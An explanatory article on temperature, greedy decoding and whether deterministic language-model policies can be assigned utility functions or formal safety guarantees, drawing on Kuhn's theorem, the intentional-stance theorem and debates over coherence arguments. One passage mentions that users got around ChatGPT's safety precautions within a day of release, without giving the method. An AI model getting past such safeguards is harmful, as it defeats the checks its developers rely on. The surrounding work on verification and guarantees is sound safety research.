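# Deterministic language-model policies as a basis for utility functions and guarantees about AI agents

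## What is a language-model policy, and why would anyone want it to be deterministic?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. An AI agent, as meant here, is a language model connected to tools such as a database, a browser or a code editor, so that its output determines what happens next outside the text. Agents usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions.

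Much of the theory of artificial agents assumes that an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and that it takes the action with the highest expected utility. Some people who want to apply this theory to language models propose first removing the randomness from the model's output. They think a model that always does the same thing in the same situation is the kind of system that can have a utility function and that we can prove things about. The proposal looks easy to carry out because a single setting, the temperature, controls how random the output is.

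### From text to action

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, follows a customer-support agent through a refund dispute. The agent's software first assembles a text from the conversation so far, the refund policy, the account history and a list of tools. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token, which is added to the end of the text. The scoring and picking repeat until the output is complete. The agent's software then parses the output into an action, such as a call to the order-lookup tool. The result is added to the text, and the next round begins.

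The formula is the softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the support agent has only three options, each a single token, with logits 2, 1 and 0. (Real tokenizers split tool names into several tokens, which changes nothing important.)

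| Temperature | Look up order (logit 2) | Escalate (logit 1) | Ask for details (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Limit as T → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logits are the same in every row, but temperature changes how much a difference between them affects the probabilities. The ratio between two probabilities is exp(logit gap / T), so a gap of 1 gives a ratio of about 2.7 at T = 1, 7.4 at T = 0.5 and 22,000 at T = 0.1.

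At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software handles this setting separately and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, the limit of the softmax splits the probability evenly between them. Hydari and Iqbal point out that greedy decoding instead typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so it stays deterministic. In practice, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, documents that the outputs of commercial services still vary at this setting.

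Small chances of sampling a token other than the most likely one add up over a long output. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the model reproduces the greedy text in only about 37 percent of runs. In a chat, the result may be a different turn of phrase, but an agent can write a database query that returns active and pending customers in one run and only active customers in another.

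Fixing the random seed can also make a model's output repeatable, at any temperature. Computers take their random draws from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose whole sequence of draws follows from a starting number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, text, decoder and seed produce the same output, assuming that equal texts give exactly equal logits. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities, receive the same draw and append the same token, so their texts are still equal at the next step. But the seed is arbitrary, and a different one might have produced a different action in the same situation. Anyone who wants determinism in order to find out what a model prefers will want greedy decoding, where the action depends on the logits and, in a tie, on a fixed rule.

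### Policies, and the two places where chance enters

A policy is a rule of behaviour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines it as a function that takes a history, meaning everything the agent has done and received so far, and returns a probability distribution over next actions. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action probability 1 after every history. Otherwise it is stochastic.

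When a language model is treated as a policy, the history is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy has to include the decoder and its settings, because the same weights give a stochastic policy at temperature T = 1 and a deterministic one under greedy decoding. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a language model is stochastic before specifying how to decode from it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes the temperature in its formula for the policy. The model itself is commonly called the policy, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the two words interchangeably, but that usage is too loose for the question here.

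One can also describe the same agent's policy over tokens or over parsed actions. The probability of a tool call is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that parse into it. If an agent phrases its plan in a dozen ways but always looks up the order, its policy is stochastic over tokens and deterministic over actions. For most questions about what an agent will do, the policy over actions is the relevant one.

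The environment can be random even when the policy is deterministic. In Leike's framework, the environment is a second function that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over what the agent receives next. The probability of a whole history is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the response. Suppose the support agent runs at T = 1 and looks up the order with probability 0.67, and the order database answers nine times in ten. The history "look up order, get an answer" then has probability 0.67 × 0.9, or about 0.60. Under greedy decoding, the first factor becomes 1 and the second stays at 0.9.

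Changing web pages, the documents a search tool retrieves and customers' varying replies are all part of the environment, not the policy. An agent with a deterministic policy can still behave differently on Monday and Tuesday because its history is different on each day.

In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) describe the four combinations of deterministic or stochastic agent with deterministic or stochastic environment. They note that all four are in routine use, often with pseudo-random generators that let a deterministic agent simulate a stochastic one, while most of the theory assumes that both agent and environment are stochastic. They then ask whether agents can be translated from one setting to another without changing which of them does better. For certain pairs of settings, they prove that no translation of the kind they define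 exists. Their condition is sufficient for preserving comparisons between agents, but they do not show that it is necessary, so the result does not prove that the settings differ in every sense that matters. It is still a reason not to assume that a theorem about deterministic agents also holds for sampled ones, or the reverse.

### Utility functions and guarantees

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or, more generally, to each whole history. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each history is given the policy and the environment. Suppose that for the support agent a settled dispute is worth 1 and an unsettled one 0, and that looking up the order settles the dispute with probability 0.9, escalating with probability 0.7 and asking for details with probability 0.5. At T = 1 the expected utility is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.7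 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.82. Expected utility already averages over chance in the environment, so any problem would have to come from chance in the policy.

A guarantee is a proved statement about behaviour under stated assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that producing one requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification within that model. The result may be a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. For the support agent, a strict guarantee might be that no run ever issues a refund above a set amount without human approval, and a probabilistic one might be that the chance that a run does so is below one in a million.

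Tests alone can't guarantee how an AI agent will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Testing is weaker still when a policy samples its outputs, because it can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same input. A thousand independent clean runs on the same input would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate on that input is below about 0.3 percent. With a deterministic policy and a fixed environment, one run is enough to show whether the policy fails on that input. Engineers already make use of this, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for regression tests and for replaying incidents.

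Even a deterministic policy cannot be tested on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different texts just twenty tokens long. A guarantee over all inputs therefore needs a proof that covers them together.

### The argument for setting the temperature to zero

With these terms in place, the argument goes like this:

1. A utility function describes a system that makes one definite choice in each situation. An agent that maximises expected utility has no use for a weighted coin when one of its options scores higher than the others.
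2. A language model that samples makes no such choice. It has a distribution over actions, and the action that comes out on a particular run is an accident of the draw, so it would be a mistake to take it for the model's preference.
3. Setting the temperature to zero gives the model one action per situation. One can then attribute a utility function to it and start proving guarantees.

The first step comes from the older picture of agents as maximisers of expected utility. Leike's thesis, which belongs to that tradition, is mainly about finding a policy that maximises expected reward in an unknown environment. One of the agents it studies is AIXI, an idealised learner that would need unlimited computing power. In this kind of work, the theorist starts with a goal and derives the behaviour from it. Training produces a language model's weights, but nobody writes a utility function into them,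 so an observer who wants one has to infer it from what the model does. Step 3 assumes that this inference becomes possible once the behaviour is definite. Theorists in the older tradition had little reason to check that assumption, because they started with the goal.

Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, written after a year of trying to extract utility functions from language models, also treats the randomness of their output as evidence against their having any. Nottingham proposes giving up the utility function and keeping the probabilities, treating the model as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. Nottingham still wants "near-guarantees" about behaviour, and would pursue them by starting with a tightly restricted range of inputs and widening it slowly. A reader who commented on the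 essay agreed that these models do not maximise anything, but attributed this to training on random text and short snippets of action. Training on a rational agent's full sequences of decisions, the reader suggested, might have produced something close to a deterministic maximiser. If that is right, lowering the temperature makes the output less random but does not address the underlying cause, which is the training data.

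So the argument contains three separate claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the other two.

Determinism seems unnecessary for attributing a utility function, at least at first sight. The softmax has the same form as the multinomial logit model, which economists use to estimate people's utilities from how often they choose each option. The probabilities are the evidence in that approach, and greedy decoding discards most of that evidence.

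Determinism may also not be enough to make a utility function useful. Nottingham cites Daniel Paleka's observation that many of the preferences people find in language models are statistical tendencies that flip when the wording or context changes. This is a more awkward problem than randomness, and greedy decoding does not fix it. A model can consistently favour one option under one phrasing and the opposite under another, and it is not obvious that a utility function fitted to such behaviour would be worth having.

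The last claim is that guarantees need determinism. As a claim about all guarantees, it is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, because an upper bound on the probability of harm also makes sense for a policy that samples. A deterministic policy would not always remove the need for such bounds either. If the database fails one time in ten, a guarantee that the agent settles the dispute has to be probabilistic, whatever the temperature.

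## Why can a utility function single out only a deterministic policy?

The argument for temperature zero began with the claim that a utility function describes a system with one definite choice in each situation. A version of this claim can be proved. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no policy has a higher expected utility, and uniquely optimal if every policy that behaves differently has a lower one. Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function, but no stochastic policy is uniquely optimal for any. The proof relies mostly on the fact that an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. A stochastic policy can still be optimal, but only in a tie with other policies.

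### A single choice

Suppose an agent picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its expected utility is 0.7 u(A) + 0.3 u(B), where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options. If u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0.5, that comes to 0.85, while an agent that always picks A gets 1. Whenever one option has higher utility, moving probability to it raises the expected utility, so the best policy is to always pick that option. If the two utilities are equal, every policy has the same expected utility. No choice of u(A) and u(B) therefore makes the 0.7/0.3 policy better than all others.

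*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an essay on agents that randomise, states the general result that a random choice among any number of options is optimal only if every option it might pick is optimal. The essay concludes that an agent with a utility function and the ability to rewrite itself would be under pressure to remove its own randomness. This pressure exists only where the options differ in value, because the agent gains nothing by removing randomness between tied options.

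Greedy decoding does not necessarily produce the best deterministic policy. If escalating were the only action that settled the dispute, the support agent would succeed 24 percent of the time at T = 1 but never under greedy decoding, where it always looks up the order. Some deterministic policy always does at least as well as sampling, but which one depends on the utility function, and greedy decoding chooses actions using only the logits.

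### Drawing all the lots in advance

The argument needs another step when an agent acts many times, because the agent's later choices depend on what happened earlier. That step is to imagine that the agent makes all its random draws before it starts.

Suppose the support agent first looks up the order, with probability 0.7, or ends its part by handing the case to a human, with probability 0.3. The database responds to a lookup with probability 0.9. If it responds, the agent grants the refund with probability 0.8 and refuses it with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, the agent promises to try again tomorrow or hands the case over, with probability 0.5 each.

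The agent could instead draw its actions before the conversation, one for the opening, one for the case where the database answers and one for the case where it doesn't, and write them in a table. During the conversation it only reads from the table. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tables, and each is a deterministic policy. The agent draws the table "look up, refund after an answer, promise to retry after silence" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28.

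Nobody could tell this agent from the original by watching the conversations. For example, the original looks up the order, gets an answer and grants the refund with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504. Two of the tables allow that history. They differ only in what the agent does if the database doesn't answer, and each has probability 0.28. Since the database answers with probability 0.9, this agent produces the same history with probability (0.28 + 0.28) × 0.9 = 0.504.

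For any policy that sees its whole history, drawing a table of actions first gives each history the same probability as sampling the actions one at a time. The probability of a history is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the environment. Drawing the table first leaves the environment's factors unchanged, and the history can occur only if the table holds the right action at each point along the way. A history gets longer with every step, so no run reads the same entry twice. Since the entries are drawn separately, the probability that they are all right is the product of the policy's probabilities.

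Both procedures therefore give every history the same probability, and so the same expected utility. If the possible tables are π₁, π₂ and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, then

EU(π) = w₁ EU(π₁) + w₂ EU(π₂) + …

Game theorists call the equivalence Kuhn's theorem, after a 1953 paper by Harold Kuhn. A player who randomises at each step is using what they call a behavioural strategy. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) describes a mixed strategy as one in which the player draws a deterministic strategy once at the start and then follows it. By the same theorem, every mixed strategy also has a behavioural equivalent.

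An agent that makes ten yes-or-no choices in a row, with no input in between, has 1,023 possible histories at which to choose, and so 2¹⁰²³ possible tables. These tables produce only 1,024 different behaviours, because most entries in a table are for histories that its own earlier choices rule out. If the run has no fixed end, there can be infinitely many different behaviours, and *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) points out that Kuhn's theorem relies on allowing mixtures of infinitely many strategies. But for one class of decision problems, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that a finite mixture of deterministic policies is always enough to match a policy's scores, even when several scores count at once.

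The tables can also be more complicated than the policy they come from. An agent that tosses the same coin at every step needs no memory, but a table drawn from its tosses is an arbitrary list of outcomes. *Mixing Any Cocktail* notes that the deterministic strategies needed to replace a finite-memory random strategy may require infinite memory.

A fixed seed makes a sampling model deterministic, so a model that gets a new random seed for each run picks a deterministic policy at random and then follows it. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) uses the same device in a proof. It represents a randomised policy as a collection of deterministic policies, each labelled by a number between 0 and 1, and the agent draws the number uniformly. Randomising therefore can't improve on the best deterministic policy.

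### Why a stochastic policy can tie but never win

Suppose a refund has a utility of 1, handing the case to a human 0.6, promising to retry 0.5 and a refusal 0. Under the worst of the eight tables, the support agent looks up the order, refuses after an answer and promises to retry after silence, which gives an expected utility of 0.05. Under the best, it looks up the order, grants the refund after an answer and hands the case to a human after silence, which gives 0.96. The sampling agent's expected utility is the weighted average over all eight tables, about 0.72.

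Let V be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. A stochastic policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it might draw. None of these can exceed V, and a single lower one would pull the average below V, so a stochastic policy is optimal only if every deterministic policy it might draw is optimal too. At least two of those behave differently, or the policy would not be stochastic. An optimal stochastic policy therefore always ties with policies that behave differently from it.

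### A utility function for any deterministic policy

Proving the converse requires, for any deterministic policy π, a utility function for which π is the only optimal policy. The simplest such function assigns utility 1 to a whole history if every action in it is the one π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

By this measure π always scores 1, the maximum. Any other policy scores the probability that it never departs from π. Under the utility function built for greedy decoding, the model that reproduced the greedy text in 37 percent of runs scores 0.37.

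Giving one point for each action that agrees with π can fail when actions affect how long the run lasts. For example, if π ends the conversation at once, it earns one point, while a policy that says something else first and then does what π would have done for the next nine steps earns nine. Scoring the whole history avoids this problem because a single departure from π loses all the points.

The 0/1 function still fails to single out π when there are histories that the environment never produces. Suppose the order database never returns the message "account frozen". A policy that agrees with π everywhere except after that message also scores 1. One solution is to count two policies as the same if they differ only after histories that can't occur. That is reasonable as long as the agent stays in the same environment, but somebody may later connect it to a database that does return the message.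 The other solution is to score the policies in an environment where every possible observation has some chance of occurring after every history. Any difference in behaviour along π's path then lowers the score, so π is uniquely optimal.

### The theorem of McGregor, timorl and Virgo

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take the second route and prove both halves of the result in one framework. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They imagine a theorist who knows the probability of each thing a system might do after any sequence of inputs. The theorist wants to know which goals and beliefs would make that behaviour the best possible.

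Time runs in steps, and the system has finitely many possible inputs and actions. The theorist describes a goal by an environment with an extra signal, hidden from the system, that can report success at any step. The theorist supposes that the system aims to maximise the probability of at least one success. This is a special case of maximising expected utility, where utility is 1 for at least one success and 0 for none. The environment is the one the theorist supposes the system believes it is in, which may be nothing like its real surroundings, so the environment represents both the belief and the goal. If exactly one policy is optimal for such an environment, anyone who knows the environment can work out what the system will do.

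The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). To show that no environment specifies a stochastic policy, the paper splits the policy at a single history instead of drawing a whole table. If the policy chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at that history, it can be compared with two others that choose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 there, choose B otherwise, and match the original everywhere else. The original's chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well, and the original is not uniquely optimal. The method also covers endless runs, where each individual table may have probability zero, as with an agent that tosses a coin forever.

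For the other half, the paper constructs a "uniform testing environment" for any deterministic policy π:

1. At each step the environment sends an observation drawn uniformly from all the possible ones, and success occurs with probability 3/4.
2. As long as the system acts as π would, this continues.
3. After the first departure, success never occurs again.

A system that follows π eventually succeeds with probability 1, because its chance of having had no success after k steps is (1/4)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero. A policy that behaves differently has a shortest history after which its probabilities differ from those of π. If that history is k steps long and there are n possible observations, the environment produces it without any success with probability 1/(4n)ᵏ. The policy then departs from π with some probability q. Success in that step doesn't depend on the action, so the policy still has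 a 3/4 chance of succeeding then, but it has no chance afterwards. Its probability of never succeeding is therefore at least (q/4) × 1/(4n)ᵏ, which is above zero, so only π succeeds with probability 1.

The value 3/4 is arbitrary, but it has to be strictly between 0 and 1. If success were certain at some step, nothing the system did afterwards would matter and many policies would tie. McGregor and colleagues prove that, for a similar reason, an environment can specify a policy only if every observation remains possible while the system follows that policy; otherwise it leaves the same gap as the 0/1 function.

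Together, the two halves show that some environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues do not find this mathematically surprising, but they describe it as in a sense a "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by their behaviour. Every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for something, whether or not that something tells us anything about the system.

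π can outperform another policy by only a tiny margin. Suppose the observations are single tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and a policy departs from π only after one particular input of twenty tokens. Its chance of success then falls short of 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁰⁶. π is still uniquely optimal, but nobody could find the difference by watching the two policies act.

Ten years earlier, Leike and Hutter (2015) published a related construction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, an agent that starts with a prior, a set of weights on all the environments it considers possible. They keep the rewards fixed and change the prior. Their "dogmatic prior" gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy and gives zero reward forever after any departure. With rewards between 0 and 1, they can set the weights to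 make a departure worth less than any positive ε. Following the policy is then the only optimal action as long as it is worth more than ε. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they can make ε small enough that this holds for every history the policy can lead to. The agent never learns that a departure wouldn't actually end its rewards, because following the policy produces no evidence about what a departure would bring. Leike and Hutter define policies as deterministic, so their paper has no counterpart to the result about stochastic ones.

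### Optimal without being uniquely optimal

A stochastic policy also has a utility function, because every policy is optimal if every history has the same utility. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" produces the same result through the agent's beliefs. It makes an agent with a finite lifetime expect random bits to scramble its actions before they reach the environment. Whatever the agent does, it expects the environment to receive noise, so all policies have the same expected reward.

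A utility function can also favour some policies over others without singling one out. The table shows how three policies score when there are three options, A, B and C.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Always A | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 0.5, B 0.5 | Which policies are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All that never choose C |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Only "always A" |

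The middle row is the closest a utility function can come to describing the policy with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. It rules out C, but it can't account for A being more likely than B. A utility function can determine which actions an optimal policy may take, but not how likely each of those actions is.

The middle row usually does not apply to a language model. If the temperature is above zero and the decoder does not cut off unlikely tokens, every action the model could write has some chance of occurring. The model is then optimal only for utility functions that give all of its possible actions the same expected utility.

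The theorem is about exact optimality, so it matters less for a policy that is nearly deterministic. At T = 0.1, the support agent with logits 2, 1 and 0 looks up the order with probability 0.99995. If looking up the order is worth 1 and the other actions 0, the agent scores 0.99995 on average, and greedy decoding scores 1. Only greedy decoding is optimal, but for most purposes the utility function describes both policies equally well. A utility function that gives 1 to the likelier action and 0 to the other describes a policy that splits 0.7 to 0.3 much less well, because that policy scores 0.3 below the optimum.

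So the theorem supports part of the case for temperature zero, because a utility function can determine an agent's exact behaviour only if the policy is deterministic. A stochastic policy can still qualify when the behaviour only has to be optimal or nearly optimal.

### What the proof relies on

The averaging step requires a random mixture of policies to score exactly the weighted average of its parts. Expected utility meets this requirement by definition, because it is linear in probabilities, but other scoring rules need not. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* also studies concave scoring rules, under which a mixture can score higher than the average of its parts, so a random choice can be strictly best.

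Making the random choices in advance requires what game theorists call perfect recall, which means the agent remembers everything it has observed and done. It doesn't have to know everything about its surroundings. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* distinguishes perfect recall from perfect information, and the support agent can have perfect recall without knowing whether the customer is telling the truth.

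Perfect recall and expected utility guarantee different things, as Aryal and Stauber (2014) illustrate in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*. They consider players who hold a set of beliefs about their opponents instead of a single probability distribution. With perfect recall, the mixed strategy and the step-by-step strategy still lead to the same outcomes under each belief in the set. But without expected utility, Kuhn's theorem no longer guarantees that a plan that looks best at the start also looks best at every later point.

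Drawing the agent's choices in advance doesn't work without memory, because the proof relies on no run reading the same table entry twice. An agent that can't tell its first choice from its second, and picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 each time, does A and then B with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A table for this agent has only one entry, so it yields either A twice or B twice, and no mixture of tables reproduces the agent's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which a stochastic policy is uniquely optimal among policies without memory.

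A language model that reads the full transcript at every step has perfect recall in the sense the proof requires. If the agent's software deletes old messages to save space, the model can receive the same text at two different points in a run, and the proof no longer applies.

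## What does a utility function attributed to a deterministic policy tell us?

The triviality objection is that if every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function, then knowing that an agent maximises a utility function tells us nothing about what it will do. That description fits all 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. Each policy is uniquely optimal for its own 0/1 function, which gives 1 only to histories in which every action is the one the policy would choose. We have to know the policy already to compute this function.

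### An agent that trades in circles

Suppose a deterministic agent holds one of three goods, A, B or C, and some money. Whenever somebody offers, it pays one cent to trade A for B, B for C or C for A. If it starts with A and a dollar, three trades leave it with A and 97 cents. After 99 trades it has A and one cent, and after the hundredth it has B and no money.

No utility function over goods and money explains these trades if more money is better. Write u(A, 100) for the utility of having A and 100 cents. Any offer might be the last, so each trade has to be worth making for its own sake:

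u(B, 99) ≥ u(A, 100), u(C, 98) ≥ u(B, 99), u(A, 97) ≥ u(C, 98)

Together these inequalities give u(A, 97) ≥ u(A, 100), so the agent would have to like A with 97 cents at least as much as A with a dollar. If the utility function ignores money, the trades require u(B) ≥ u(A), u(C) ≥ u(B) and u(A) ≥ u(C), so all three utilities must be equal.

Over whole histories, however, the agent has a simple utility function, the number of trades it makes. It maximizes this function, and the three cents it pays per cycle buy trades, which the function values. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this to paying an airline for a round trip. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has tricked them.

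### The dispute over coherence arguments

Circular trades are the standard example in coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent without a consistent utility function will act against its own interests. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), somebody prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free, ending up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice does strictly better.

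The essay extends the argument to gambles with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, these preferences mean

u($1M) > 0.9 u($5M) and 0.5 u($1M) < 0.45 u($5M)

Doubling both sides of the last inequality gives u($1M) < 0.9 u($5M), so no utility function fits. Yudkowsky then describes how such a person loses money. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets nothing or gets the option selected by a switch, which starts at the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the 90 percent chance of $5 million, because they prefer a 45 percent overall chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If they win the toss, they prefer the certain million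 again and pay another penny to move the switch back.

Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI will by default look to us like an expected utility maximiser, since we won't be able to catch it acting on circular preferences. He concedes in the footnotes that none of his demonstrations is a real proof, and that the pizza example assumes the agent prefers more money to less.

These examples also assume that the agent chooses deterministically. The pizza eater accepts every swap, and each acceptance counts as evidence of a preference. An agent that samples its choices can trade in a circle without having circular preferences. If its logits for three goods are 2, 1 and 0, at T = 1 it will trade the best good for the worst in about 12 percent of such offers. After enough offers it will have paid to trade all the way around the loop, although its logits rank the goods consistently.

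Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses the triviality objection to show that the mathematics alone does not imply that an intelligent agent will pursue goals. Shah's version of the 0/1 utility function gives one point per matching action, and it fits any behaviour as long as all runs have the same length. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility in this sense, and there is no obvious way to exploit it. Shah does not deny that people may build AI systems that pursue goals, but that prediction rests on what people will do rather than on the mathematics.

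Shah's construction also requires a deterministic policy, because a stochastic policy has no single action to reward. It assumes a world without chance too. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, places conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. Shah notes that without gambles, the only remaining condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If the options are whole histories, an observer can always find preferences that satisfy this condition by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

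*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training might provide such a connection. If developers score an agent by the outcomes it reaches, a policy that spends its budget going in circles will score lower than one that doesn't. But then the training is the reason to expect goals, and it would be an equally good reason if the agent sampled its actions.

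*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), raises a different objection. Writers on AI safety often claim that certain theorems imply an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none implies this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a representation exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and complete.

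Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid losses. Suppose it prefers A to a slightly worse A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. It might trade A for B and then B for A⁻, ending up worse off than it started. It can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This argument also works only if the agent makes definite choices, because it must follow the rule every time. If it sampled its second choice, it would sometimes end up with A⁻.

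Some commenters replied that Thornley's definition was too narrow. Yudkowsky's essay uses the term for any result of the form "if you are not harming yourself in this way, your choices have that structure", which leaves room for judgement about what counts as harm. Others found it odd to exclude von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a utility function from a few plausible conditions. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *there are no coherence theorems*, the reply consists of quotations from earlier writers, one of whom wrote that any system that does not act like an expected utility maximiser "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner". So people did make the strong claim, and Thornley seems right that it is not a theorem. The looser idea survives, but we can learn something about a particular agent from it only after we have said what that agent would count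 as a loss.

Thornley also points out that an agent forced to choose may do so arbitrarily, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers one option or even that it is indifferent. This point matters more for greedy decoding, because a greedy decoder that breaks ties by vocabulary order will pick the same token every time, and that regularity is not evidence of a preference.

### Utilities over final states

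One reply to the triviality objection is to limit what the utility function may depend on. In John Wentworth and David Lorell's toy coherence theorem, utility depends only on the final state (the post is collected in the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*).

The theorem assumes an environment that runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. The agent's only reward is the value of the final state it reaches. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so the theorem excludes that case as trivial. It identifies the policies that are not optimal for any other assignment of values.

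The proof works backwards from the final states. Let V(s, t) be the highest final value the agent can still reach from state s at time t. An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can move to X or Y from either of two states at the same time step, and the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that V(X) is at least V(Y), and the second implies that V(Y) is at least V(X), so the two are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from X and from Y must then have equal values too. Each such reversal forces two final states to have equal values. If these equalities connect all the final states, directly or through chains, only the trivial assignment is left. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, and some ranking of the groups always makes the policy optimal.

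For example, a policy might always stay in its current state even though it could move to any other. A utility function that fits these choices must rate each state at least as high as every other, so it gives them all the same value. The agent that trades in circles fails in the same way if its trades are free and the states are just the goods it holds.

If the state includes money, "A and 97 cents" is a different state from "A and a dollar", and a utility function that favours having less money makes all of the agent's trades optimal. An observer can call the agent incoherent only by assuming that it wants to keep its money, and nothing in its behaviour supports that assumption.

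The ban on rewards along the way is essential. Suppose final states are worth between 0 and 10, and the agent also receives 11 for each action that agrees with its policy. Departing from the policy then loses at least 11 and gains at most 10, so any policy can again be made optimal. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* concludes that coherence is a real constraint only on long-range planning, because short-term utility functions fit even the behaviour of a rock.

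The same essay illustrates the constraint with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99 into the most valuable number possible. From 23, the permitted operations lead to 22, 23, 25 or 70. The value of holding 23 at step 5 should therefore equal the highest value among those four numbers at step 6, whatever the final numbers are worth. According to the essay, a system whose stored values break such an equation does not maximise any utility function over final numbers. That is too strong, because adding 1 to every value at step 6 breaks the equation without changing a single choice. The essay's test of the choices themselves is more reliable. It considers an agent that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, and it reads these choices in two ways:

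- If agents randomise whenever options tie, a deterministic agent has no ties. Each swap then shows a strict preference, and no values fit all three.
- If agents may break ties as they like, the three foods must have equal value, though other things can still differ.

A policy that gives every reachable state some probability does much worse on this test. A stochastic policy can be optimal only when the options it randomizes between are tied, so all the final states this policy can reach must have equal value, and only the trivial utility function fits it.

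Whether the theorem constrains a language model depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, two different transcripts can never lead to the same next one. The agent therefore never faces the same pair of options from two different states, so no reversal can occur and the theorem rules out no policy. The theorem can rule out a policy only if the states are facts outside the text, such as whether the customer has received a refund. But the proof requires the agent to see the whole state, and the agent often can't see such facts.

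### Short utility functions

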